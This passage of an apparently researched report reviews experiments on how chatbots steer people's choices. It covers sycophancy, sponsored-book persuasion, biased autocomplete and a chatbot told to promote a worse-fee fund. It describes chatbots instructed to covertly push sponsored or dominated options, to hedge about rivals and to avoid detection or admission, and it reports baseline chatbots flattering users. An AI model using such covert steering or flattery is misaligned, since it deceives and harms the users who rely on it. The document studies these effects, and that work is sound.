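In a third experiment, participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures. The share of participants choosing a white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The pictures gave no advice, but the two groups' changes differed by about 7 percentage points.

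Glickman and Sharot leave open how long such shifts last. A double wedge could help answer this if the evaluator keeps recording choices after the advice stops. Wang and Baiocchi's estimates use each "stop" group only in its first round without advice. In a 12-round trial, though, people whose advice stops in round 6 provide six more rounds of data. If 44% of them choose the favoured option in round 6 and 41% in round 12, while the "never" group stays at 40%, three quarters of the drift left in round 6 has faded by round 12.

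## Ordinary chatbots with no instruction to steer

A chatbot can shift people's choices even if nobody has told it to. Training may have biased it toward certain answers or brands, which would push all its users in much the same direction. It may also be sycophantic, meaning it flatters users and supports what they already think. Sycophancy would push people in different directions because they start with different opinions, so an evaluator has to measure it separately from directional drift.

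### Polarization and drift

Suppose four people are deciding what percentage of their savings to invest in shares. Without advice, two of them lean low and would choose 20 and 40, and two lean high and would choose 60 and 80. The table shows what four kinds of advice might do.

| Advice | Leaning low | Leaning high | Average | Gap between the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 40 | 60, 80 | 50 | 40 |
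| Pushes each person further their own way | 10, 30 | 70, 90 | 50 | 60 |
| Pushes everyone up by 10 | 30, 50 | 70, 90 | 60 | 40 |
| Tells everyone 50 (weight 0.25) | 27.5, 42.5 | 57.5, 72.5 | 50 | 30 |
| Tells everyone 80 (weight 0.25) | 35, 50 | 65, 80 | 57.5 | 30 |

Polarization means people move further toward the side they started on, so the gap widens. The second row shows polarization without drift, and a company that sells shares would gain nothing from it, because the average investment stays at 50. The third row shows drift without polarization.

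In the last two rows the gap shrinks by a quarter, which is depolarization. When everyone gets the same advice, the gap shrinks by a fraction equal to the weight people give it, whatever the advice is. But advice of 50 doesn't change the average, while advice of 80 raises it by 7.5 points, so finding that advice brought people closer together doesn't rule out drift.

### Measuring flattery separately from its effect

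The largest study of ordinary chatbots and people's choices was mainly about polarization. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 US adults online in March 2026 and gave each person ten tasks from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments, estimating a tax bill and rating an economic policy, and most paid real money. Conlon and Schwardmann took the set from earlier research, so they couldn't pick tasks to suit a particular result.

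After reading a task, participants said which of two directions they were leaning in, such as sending little or a substantial amount. They were then randomly assigned either to choose straight away or to chat with an AI for up to four minutes first. About 10,000 chats took place, half with a baseline chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT and half with a version told to make participants feel confident about their leaning. Both versions ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, which are well behind the current models.

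The researchers measured sycophancy using only the text of the chats. They listed 201 considerations that favoured one direction or the other across the tasks. In a task that paid people to count things, for example, the good hourly wage was a reason to do more and boredom was a reason to do less. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, recorded which considerations the chatbot had raised. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants who checked a sample.

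The baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. On average, 62% of the considerations in a chat were on the participant's side. In all 30 tasks, the chatbot agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticized.

The researchers tested whether the chatbot looked sycophantic only because users steered the conversation toward their own reasons. They examined its first replies to the 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, and the difference was still 23 points. They also sent the messages to 54 other models, all of which raised more supporting than opposing considerations.

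### Why sycophantic advice brought people together

Before publishing the results, Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Of these, 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to polarize choices.

Chats with the baseline chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. They lowered choices by 0.11 standard deviations among people who leaned up and raised them by 0.10 among people who leaned down. Without a chat, the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the chats closed about a fifth of the gap. Part of this may be noise from three tasks with only two possible answers. When nearly everyone picks the answer they lean toward, any random change of mind brings the groups closer. When people's stated certainty replaced their choices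 in those three tasks, the effect fell from 0.21 standard deviations to 0.13 (in the version of the analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks).

The weight of advice helps to explain how a chatbot can flatter people and still bring them together. Suppose the low side would choose 30 on average and the high side 70, and the chatbot accommodates both by suggesting 40 to the first and 60 to the second. With a weight of 0.25, the two sides end up at 32.5 and 67.5. The advice favoured each side's view, but it was more moderate than the people who received it. In general,

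change in gap = −w × (gap between the two sides − gap between the advice they get)

Advice therefore polarizes people only if the advice given to the two sides differs by more than their own views do. Real chats contain arguments instead of a single number, but the same reasoning probably applies. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot, even while agreeing, mentioned things people had overlooked, and someone who leans toward a higher answer is more likely to have overlooked a reason for a lower one. The baseline chats reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer, which supports this explanation.

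In the more sycophantic version, 77% of the chatbot's considerations supported the participant. This version narrowed the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations compared with no chat, which could be chance. So sycophancy pushes people apart, but in these tasks even strong sycophancy only cancelled the effect of the useful information. Participants also rated this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

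These averages are a poor measure of drift. About half of the participants leaned each way in most tasks, so the shifts of −0.11 and +0.10 almost cancel. But "up" means something different in each task, such as giving more to a stranger in one and forecasting higher company earnings in another. If the chatbot made everyone more generous and more pessimistic about earnings, the two drifts would cancel in the pooled figures. To measure drift, an evaluator would need to name a favoured option for each task and compare average choices within that task.

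In the task closest to a purchase, people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. It was also the only task in which the baseline chats seemed to polarize choices (p = 0.054). With 30 tasks, chance alone should produce one or two such results. Wider disagreement about the price also would not by itself earn a coffee seller more.

### A donation experiment that found no shift

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared average answers to a single question. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, of whom 149 served as the human advisers and 423 made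 a decision.

The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The trial could have missed a fairly large shift. The difference between the AI group and the group without advice was £4.60, with a standard error of about £2.90. By the usual calculation, the smallest shift that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting was about £8 (2.8 × £2.90). That is more than a quarter of the average donation without advice. It is also about 0.34 standard deviations, three times the shift in either of Conlon and Schwardmann's groups.

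The comparison of averages would also miss depolarization of any size, because cuts by generous people and increases by stingy ones would cancel out.

Participants who got advice had to state a provisional amount before the conversation, and this amount strongly predicted their final donation. Adjusting for it would nearly halve the standard error and reduce the smallest detectable difference between AI and human advice to roughly £4. But the group without advice never stated a provisional amount, so the comparison between advice and no advice, which matters most for drift, can't be adjusted this way. Those groups also differed in whether they named a figure first, which might itself affect what people give. Asking everyone for a provisional amount would have solved both problems.

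The amounts the AI suggested are another reason to expect little movement. It suggested an amount in 64% of its conversations, and the average was £36.70, only £6.30 more than people gave without advice. If people had moved 39% of the way toward that amount, the average in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, donations would have risen by about £1.60 across the whole group (0.64 × 0.39 × £6.30), which the trial had almost no chance of detecting. Donations were lower in the AI group, which may be due to chance or to other parts of the conversations.

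Testing the chatbot alone would have overstated its lean toward the charity. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. With real users, it suggested almost the same amount as the human advisers, who averaged £35.90. Its lean mostly disappeared once it was accommodating someone else's views. Going by the 20 direct answers, the lean would have been about £67 above the average donation without advice, more than ten times the figure from the conversations.

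People's opinions of the advice were also a poor predictor of its effect. They rated the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the AI affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. But final donations after AI and human advice differed by only £2.50.

### Fifteen euros to spend on clothes

Shoppers did seem to respond to ordinary chatbots in a laboratory experiment by Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*. They gave 265 participants €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Chance assigned each participant to one of four kinds of help:

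- standard online search, with no chatbot
- ChatGPT
- Google's Gemini
- a customized ChatGPT with instructions to steer users toward more expensive products within the budget

Participants in all three chatbot groups spent more on average than those who used search. The increase was largest with the customized version, at more than €1, or about 7% of the budget. The Amazon ratings of the products they bought did not differ meaningfully between the groups, so Zac and Gal conclude that the chatbots raised spending without improving quality.

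Ratings are a rough measure of quality, though. A buyer who gives a €7 T-shirt five stars may mean it is good for the price, and a €12 shirt with the same rating may well last longer. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that people got more for their money, but it can't rule it out.

The increase of more than €1 is relative to search, so it combines the effect of using a chatbot with the effect of the instruction to steer. Only a comparison with ordinary ChatGPT isolates the effect of the instruction.

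With about 66 people per group, a comparison of two groups can reliably detect only differences of at least about half a standard deviation. If the amounts people spent had a standard deviation of €3, that would be about €1.50. Effects of around €1 are therefore hard to measure in a trial of this size, and those that reach statistical significance will often be overestimates. Spending differed in the same direction for all three chatbots, which is somewhat reassuring, but all three were compared with the same search group. If that group happened to include unusually thrifty people, all three chatbots would appear to raise spending.

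Zac and Gal trace the extra spending partly to which products people saw. Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, whereas the chatbots drew attention to established brands, which often cost more. In large-scale simulations, a few of those brands made up most of the top recommendations. The customized version also used slightly more positive and emotional language. Trust doesn't explain the result, because chatbot users reported less trust than search users. They also found the task harder.

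A chatbot can steer shoppers toward certain products without a commercial motive. The large amounts of text it is trained on will contain more about famous brands than about a cheap shirt that happens to sell well this month. The resulting bias toward those brands has the same effect on their sales as paid promotion would.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably how much of the decision the chatbot controlled. In the donation experiment, everyone already knew they could give from £0 to £97, and the AI could only give reasons for choosing one amount over another. A shopper can't consider a T-shirt that never appears, so a chatbot can raise spending without persuading anyone, by choosing which few products to mention. An airline that owned a booking screen could similarly sell its own flights by listing rivals' flights on a later page.

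What the chatbot knew about the user also matters. The standard opening message in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks told the chatbot which way the participant was leaning, which gave it something to agree with. Donors could also say what they had in mind. Someone who wants a black T-shirt for under €15 may have no view on brands, so the chatbot's own tendencies determine which brand it recommends. Those tendencies push most users in the same direction, which adds up to drift.

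The baselines also differ. In the two studies with little or no average shift, the comparison group decided alone. In the shopping study, it used a search engine that favored best sellers. Part of the chatbot users' extra spending may therefore reflect the search engine steering the comparison group toward cheap, popular products. Adding a group that chose from a randomly ordered list of suitable clothes would help separate the chatbot's effect from the search engine's.

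Incentives explain less than they might seem to. Shoppers kept every euro they saved, while donors would give up money only if they won the lottery. People usually take more care when the money is certain, so shoppers should have been harder to influence. But donors may have had firmer views about charity than shoppers had about shirts.

The direction of the advice also depends on what people ask. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned some of them to talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally told them to cut back. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. An assistant that recommends the better-known shirt to a shopper may tell the same person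 to spend less when asked about a monthly budget, so a single test can't establish whether chatbots in general make people spend more or less.

### What a null result can rule out

The donation experiment had a null result, with a 95% interval for the effect of AI advice compared with no advice running from about £10 less to £1 more. The charity can therefore be fairly confident that these conversations didn't raise average donations by more than a pound or so, but it can't rule out that they cut donations by a third. Maier and colleagues also found that the data fit no difference only 2.4 times better than a spread of plausible differences, which is weak evidence for no effect.

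To show that a chatbot causes no drift that matters, an evaluator should decide in advance how large a shift would matter, then check whether the whole interval falls within that limit. With a limit of £2 in either direction, the donation experiment would fail this test. It would need about 1,100 people per group to pass, even if its estimate were exactly zero. The conclusion would apply only to the version and instructions tested, since a deployer can add a sentence telling the chatbot to promote a product without changing anything else that users see.

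## Randomly sponsored books in a shopping chat

Early in 2026, researchers at Princeton University measured how much an instruction of this kind can change what people choose. In two experiments, 2,012 Americans each picked an e-book from a catalog of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot. Some of the chatbots had instructions to promote randomly chosen books.

The participants were regular e-book readers from Prolific, an online panel. They earned $2 and expected to receive the book they picked. The catalog came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, so the sponsored books were generally good. A chatbot might be less effective at selling something plainly worse.

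### A favoured option picked by chance

When a shopper asked for novels about the Second World War, for example, the chatbot's search tool returned the five closest matches and marked one of them at random as sponsored. The search page showed ten books at a time, two of them sponsored, so a fifth of the books people saw were sponsored in both cases. Each book kept its status for the whole session.

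Because the sponsored book is chosen at random, we can calculate how often shoppers would pick it if the system treated every book alike. Suppose 60% of shoppers would pick the best-known of five books and 10% would pick each of the others. Each book has a one in five chance of being sponsored, so the expected share who pick the sponsored book is (60 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 5, or 20%. Any other split gives the same result, because the shares always add up to 100%. If more than 20% of shoppers pick sponsored books, and the excess is too large to be chance, it must come from how the system treated those books.

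The books' quality can't explain the excess either, because the sponsored books were, on average, as good and as well matched to the request as the other books. Farronato and colleagues, by contrast, needed a statistical model to separate quality from position on Amazon.

This is a content-randomized trial in which the favoured option changes from one request to the next. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* describes a simpler version with two options. Participants read a simulated social media feed with an alert about a politician who had spent taxpayers' money on a holiday in Mexico. The alert named Scott Morrison for one group and his rival, Bill Shorten, for the other, and the rest of the story was identical.

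When a trial like this favours one of two options at random, people would choose the favoured option 50% of the time on average if the push had no effect. The trial can therefore measure the average push without a neutral group, but not how strong each push was. The book experiments have the same limitation, which matters little because nobody needs to know the effect for a particular novel.

### Five ways to sell a book

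The researchers compared five conditions:

- **Search placement:** a search page listed the sponsored books at the top of each page of results.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot showed five books in a row that shoppers could swipe through, with the sponsored one first. Its instructions were to ignore the sponsorship.
- **Persuasion:** the chatbot described each book and tried hard to make the sponsored one more attractive, without revealing that it was sponsored.
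- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those books.
- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot had to push the sponsored book without raising suspicion, for example by keeping all the descriptions about equally long.

| Condition | People | Chose a sponsored book | Points above 20% |
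|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 402 | 22.4% | 2.4 |
| Chat placement | 403 | 26.8% | 6.8 |
| Persuasion | 404 | 61.2% | 41.2 |
| Labelled persuasion | 400 | 55.5% | 35.5 |
| Concealed persuasion | 403 | 40.7% | 20.7 |

The persuasion instruction produced a drift of 41 points. If nobody moved away from a sponsored book, about half of the people who would otherwise have picked a different book (41 of every 80) took the sponsored one.

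Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The 4-point gap between chat placement and search placement could be due to chance, as could search placement's 2-point lead over the baseline. Position apparently matters less for books than for batteries. With the position effect that Farronato and colleagues estimated for Amazon, the top two of ten equally attractive products would get about 32% of choices, compared with 22% here. People looking for a novel probably look past the first two books.

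The 34-point gap between persuasion and chat placement reflects more than the sponsor's interest. The persuasion chatbot wrote a description of every book, while the placement chatbot was told not to add its own, and some people may follow a chatbot's descriptions whichever book they favour. Comparing persuasion with the 20% baseline avoids this problem, because honest descriptions would favour the sponsored book no more often than any other. That 41-point difference does include a small effect of position, since the sponsored book generally came first in the persuasion condition too.

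The chats ran on five leading models at the time: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B. In the persuasion condition, 48% of the people who talked to GPT-5.2 chose a sponsored book, compared with 63% to 68% for the other models. The researchers found no significant differences between models after correcting for the number of comparisons. But each model had only about 80 people per condition, and comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only differences of about 22 percentage points or more. The results therefore show that all five models could steer shoppers, but they don't establish that the models were equally good at it.

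### Faint praise for the other books

To find out how the chatbots did it, the researchers listed eleven techniques, six that promote a book and five that disparage one. Three language models checked every book description for each technique, and a technique counted as present only if all three detected it. Their labels closely matched those of two researchers on a sample of 75 descriptions.

An honest chatbot might call one book a masterpiece and another slow, but because sponsorship was random, it would not consistently favor the sponsored books. Any consistent difference is therefore a lean in the advice. The table shows how much more often each technique was used in the sponsor's favor than against it.

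| Technique | Used on | Persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking the book to the shopper's own tastes | Sponsored book | 65 points | 33 points |
| Caveats and warnings | Rival books | 55 points | 38 points |
| Flat, minimal description | Rival books | 42 points | 8 points |

In the persuasion condition, superlatives and emotional language were also 96 points more common for sponsored books, and their descriptions were 67 words longer. Demonstrably false claims, such as an inflated rating, were only 3 points more common, so checking the descriptions for false statements would have missed nearly all of the steering.

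The chatbot's treatment of rival books predicted shoppers' choices better than its praise of the sponsored book did. Other things being equal, shoppers were 21 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot hedged about every rival but never about the sponsored book than when it hedged equally about all of them. The same comparison gave 19 points for describing rivals flatly and 12 for linking the sponsored book to the shopper's tastes. Praise had no significant association with choices, but the chatbot praised almost every sponsored book, so there were few conversations without praise for comparison.

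These links are correlations, because the researchers randomized the instructions but the chatbot picked its own techniques as the conversation went on. A shopper with vague wishes might give it more opportunity to hedge about rival books and also be easier to persuade. The two researchers also agreed less about what counts as a flat description than about any other technique. A trial could show whether the links are causal by randomly forbidding the chatbot to use one technique at a time.

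The concealed chatbots used all three techniques in the table less, which statistically accounts for a little over half of their smaller effect. The use of flat descriptions fell the most, probably because the instructions asked for descriptions of similar length.

### What the label changed

People chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often when the persuasion was labelled than when it was not. After correction for multiple comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 15 points less often to 4 points more often. The label and warning may therefore have had no effect, or they may have removed as much as a third of the drift. Even with a reduction that large, people would still have chosen sponsored books about 26 points more often than at baseline.

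The comparison is slightly weaker than it looks, because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to see a label or not. They ran the labelled and concealed conditions in February and the other three in January. Both batches of participants came from the same panel, so they were probably similar. The baseline doesn't depend on how participants were assigned, since the system marked books at random within each session.

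The researchers suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. The label's placement may also matter, because it marked only the promoted book, while much of the steering was in the descriptions of the other four. A few chatbots presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Shoppers also didn't know that the sponsorship was random. In an ordinary shop, a publisher might well pay to promote its best book, so continuing to consider a labelled book isn't necessarily a mistake.

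### Who noticed, and who kept the book

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system seemed to favour. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, would score 50%. Participants could keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead.

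| Condition | Noticed bias | Average detection score | Kept the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Labelled persuasion | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% |

About one person in nine reported bias even when the chatbot only listed the sponsored book first. Concealed persuasion shifted choices by 21 percentage points but raised the share reporting bias by only 4, which could be chance. A company relying on complaints probably couldn't have told whether its chatbot was steering people.

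The low score with labels is harder to interpret because the question asked about "bias". Someone who saw and understood the label might not call an openly advertised book biased, so more people may have recognized the promotion than the 35.1% suggests.

The share of people who kept their book did not differ significantly between conditions. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots genuinely convinced people, because people talked into a book they didn't want should have readily taken the dollar instead.

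That reading is too generous because people chose between the book and a dollar, which doesn't show whether they would have preferred the book they'd otherwise have picked. Someone who values their own pick at $5 and the sponsored book at $2 would keep either one over the dollar, so the choice wouldn't reveal the $3 loss. Offering to swap the book for one of the other four would have revealed more.

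The keep rates also show how little was at stake. The books in the catalog cost $7.40 on average, yet almost two thirds of people preferred a dollar. It is easier to change someone's mind about a novel they would sell for a dollar than about a pension. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the e-books and paid people the price instead, but nobody knew this while choosing.)

Participants then learned which books were sponsored and could reconsider. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion conditions. In the condition without labels, 26 people gave up their book for the dollar and 5 switched from the dollar to the book. The share also fell by 3 points with chat placement, where the chatbot had not tried to persuade anyone, so some of the fall may reflect a dislike of hidden sponsorship in general. The fall was no smaller among people who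 had seen labels all along, which suggests that they learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

### How far the result carries

The experiments covered one kind of product and one session of about 11 minutes, so they don't show how the effect would change with other products or repeated use. The researchers also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, and shoppers who do read outside reviews might be harder to steer. But a real advertiser could promote books that suit each shopper, which might work better than promoting random ones.

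The chatbots also had unusually forceful instructions, which made persuasion their main objective. When the sponsorship was to stay hidden, the instructions added that users had consented to deception. The 41 points show what these models could do when told to sell, but are little evidence of how often companies give such instructions.

### Warnings about a biased writing assistant

Warnings have also failed to stop AI from influencing people less obviously, by suggesting words as they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to argue that it is good, and others used one set up to argue that it is bad. The assistants changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. AIhub's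 *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that people who spent several minutes on their paragraphs were heavily influenced too, so haste alone doesn't explain the effect.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, including Jakesch, followed this up in *Science Advances* with two experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

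People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing on a five-point scale, about an eighth of its range, than those who wrote without help. The list of arguments had a smaller effect, so new information explains only part of the shift. About 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too.

The second experiment tested warnings. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people, then weeks later had them write about one of four topics with suggestions from GPT-4. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons. Because the suggestions leaned both ways, a general political trend over those weeks could not explain the results.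 A control group showed no shift.

Participants who read a warning about the bias before writing, or learned of it straight afterwards, shifted no less than people who heard nothing about it. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Naaman as saying that "nothing helped". But with 1,097 people spread over several groups, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, as it could have with the labels on books. Both results are good evidence that a warning does not remove the influence, but weaker evidence that it has no effect.

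Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not establish why writing changes opinions. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, infer their views from it, or still have the assistant's arguments fresh in mind. In each case, the argument has become partly the writer's own, which may be why doubts about the assistant come too late to prevent the shift. The experiments measured opinions only shortly after writing, so the shift may fade.

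Asking for advice in a different form may protect people better than a warning. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested a short request for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, using models that had a sponsor to promote. The request cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% on average across ten open models, and from 53.0% to zero across two OpenAI models. A table has to cover the same points for every option, which makes it harder to give the rivals a blander description. But no shoppers took part, so the test measured only bias in the advice, not its effect on what people chose. A chatbot told to conceal its aim might also fill in the table selectively.

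### Advertising in chat services

By late 2026, advertising was a large business on the biggest chat services. ChatGPT showed ads in 89 countries by October, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them since the launch about eight months earlier, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that ads are always clearly labeled. Sood's *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (2026) reports that Google also promised clear labels and was extending ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions.

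If answers stay independent, the chat placement condition is a better guide to these services than the persuasion conditions, and its drift was about 7 points rather than 41. The comparison is still loose, because the sponsored book was one of the chatbot's five results, while an ad can appear separately from the answer. But that separation may not always be obvious. In late October, *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products* (Schwartz, 2026) described a Google test that mixed ads into ordinary product results. The line above the results could read "Sponsored" and "All products", and Schwartz could not tell from the screenshots whether the products under "All products" were ads.

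## Chatbots told to recommend the worse option

In the book experiments, harm was hard to prove because readers want different things from a novel. A dominated option avoids this problem. It is worse than another option in some way and better in none, so nobody who understands the choice has a reason to pick it. If a chatbot gets more people to pick it, those people are worse off whatever their tastes.

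In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) used two funds that tracked the same virtual share index and differed only in fees, so the fund with higher fees was strictly worse. Similar choices exist in real markets. The paper cites research on Indian life insurance in which agents working on commission recommended strictly dominated policies.

### What the worse fund costs

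Each participant received 100 units of experimental currency in each of six periods. They decided once how much of it to invest every period, from 15 to 100 units, and the rest went into a savings account without interest. In each period the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. Participants saw the exact fees only after they had fixed the amount:

| | Fee on each purchase | Fee on the final value |
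|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 2 units | 9% |
| Fund B | 6 units | 3% |

The payout for someone who invests x units per period is

(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth

Growth is the same for both funds, so they differ only in the first two factors. A saver who invests 100 units gets 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 units from Fund A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 units from Fund B, each multiplied by the growth factor. Fund A therefore pays 2.2% less than Fund B however the index moves. The growth factor is 4.2 if the index falls every time, 16.6 if it rises every time and 11.1 on average, so choosing Fund A costs this saver between 8 and 33 units, or 22 on average.

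Fund B is worse for investments of up to 66 units and better from 67, because Fund A's advantage before growth is 4 − 0.06x, where x is the amount invested. This holds for every possible path of the index, so the researchers can say which fund is better for each saver without knowing the saver's attitude to risk.

Participants had little reason to work through the arithmetic, because the 22 units were worth less than 6 pence at 400 units to the pound. Someone facing a 2.2% loss on a £200,000 pension, or about £4,400, might check more carefully.

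### Promoting each fund in turn

The experiment ran online in April and May 2026 with 2,300 investors. Of these, 300 chose without advice and 1,200 first chatted with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. Its instructions were to steer people subtly toward one of the two funds, picked at random, and never admit it. The other 800 chatted with a human adviser, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked a randomly assigned fund.

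Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so after advice.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutrally presented chatbot increased good choices by almost 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and reduced them by 29 points when it promoted the worse one.

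Nearly all of the chatbot's effect came from which fund it promoted. The share of people choosing well fell 29 points when the chatbot promoted the worse fund and rose when it promoted the better one. Averaged over both directions, 61% of the chatbot's users chose well, close to the 64% who did so without advice. The fall alone would have been harder to interpret, because the chats might simply have confused people. If everyone had ended up guessing, the share would have dropped to 50% without any persuasion, but it would have dropped whichever fund the chatbot promoted.

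Comparing the two directions also gives a better measure of the harm from a conflict of interest, because a saver whose adviser profits from the worse fund loses the good advice they could have had as well as their own unaided judgment. Having the same chatbot promote the worse fund instead of the better one cut good choices by 53 points.

That comparison is also more reliable, because the chatbot promoted a randomly chosen fund. Greubel and colleagues tested the different kinds of advice on different days, so the groups differed. For example, 38% of the people without advice came from Africa, compared with 30% of those who used the neutral chatbot. Adjusting for such differences changes the rise to 21.6 points and the fall to 30.2 points, so the differences don't seem to matter much.

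The figure of 63.7% overstates how well people understood the choice. Most of those without advice picked Fund B, apparently because its management fee (the percentage of the final value) was lower, and Fund B happened to be right for about 60% of them. Simply always choosing Fund B would have done nearly as well. Sorting investors by which fund was better for them gives these shares choosing Fund A:

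| Neutral chatbot | Fund A was better | Fund B was better |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28.1% | 12.3% |
| Promoted Fund A | 74.4% | 51.6% |
| Promoted Fund B | 15.8% | 5.0% |

When the chatbot promoted Fund A, choices drifted toward it by 46 points among people the fund suited and 39 points among people it did not. The two groups had chosen to invest different amounts and may differ in other ways, but the chatbot seems to have been almost as persuasive when its advice was wrong. The people in the last column had mostly chosen well on their own and scored higher on financial literacy, but the bad advice still swayed them.

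### A disclosure that left out the direction

Half of the chatbot's users read that their bank provided it and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund the user chose. This disclosure had no measurable effect. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, people who had read the disclosure chose the better fund 0.8 percentage points more often (95% interval −7 to +9), so a modest benefit is still possible.

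The disclosure also left out which fund would earn the bonus. A suspicious investor could not tell which fund the bank favored, and the bank's interest could just as well have matched their own. A disclosure such as "We earn more if you choose Fund A" might work better, though labels identifying the sponsored book did little to protect book shoppers.

### Human advisers and the transcripts

The bank's chatbot swayed investors more than the lay advisers did, by about 10 percentage points when promoting the better fund and 14 when promoting the worse one. The evidence that it could outdo professionals is much weaker. Only 200 investors talked to a professional (someone registered as a financial adviser on the recruitment site). When the advice promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of these investors chose the better one, compared with 34.8% across both chatbot groups, a difference that could easily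 be due to chance.

The transcripts don't clearly explain the chatbots' advantage. Most investors sent only one or two messages, whether they were talking to a chatbot or a human adviser. Chatbots made arguments based on fees in 91% of conversations and human advisers in 81%, but differences in the kinds of argument accounted for almost none of the chatbots' advantage.

Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each adviser sounded on a scale from 1 to 9. Chatbots averaged 6.2 and humans 4.7, and accounting for this score reduced the gap in success from 12.2 points to 2.2. The result doesn't explain much, since it shows only that advisers who sounded persuasive tended to persuade. GPT-5 mini was also rating its own conversations, though ratings from another company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results.

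The chatbot's instructions may matter more than its style. It was instructed to avoid calculations unless someone asked for a simple one, and to answer that working out all the possible payouts was impossible. Yet two short multiplications are enough to show which fund is better. When the researchers simply asked the same model for the better fund, it was right for 99% of 1,000 randomly drawn amounts. A saver who asked a second, independent chatbot would probably have got the right answer.

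Customer satisfaction ratings would be a poor way to detect a chatbot that promotes the worse fund. Users of the neutral chatbot rated its advice 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low ratings could trigger an audit, but a firm whose chatbot always promoted the worse fund would have no higher rating to compare with.

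### Harmful choices that researchers defined in advance

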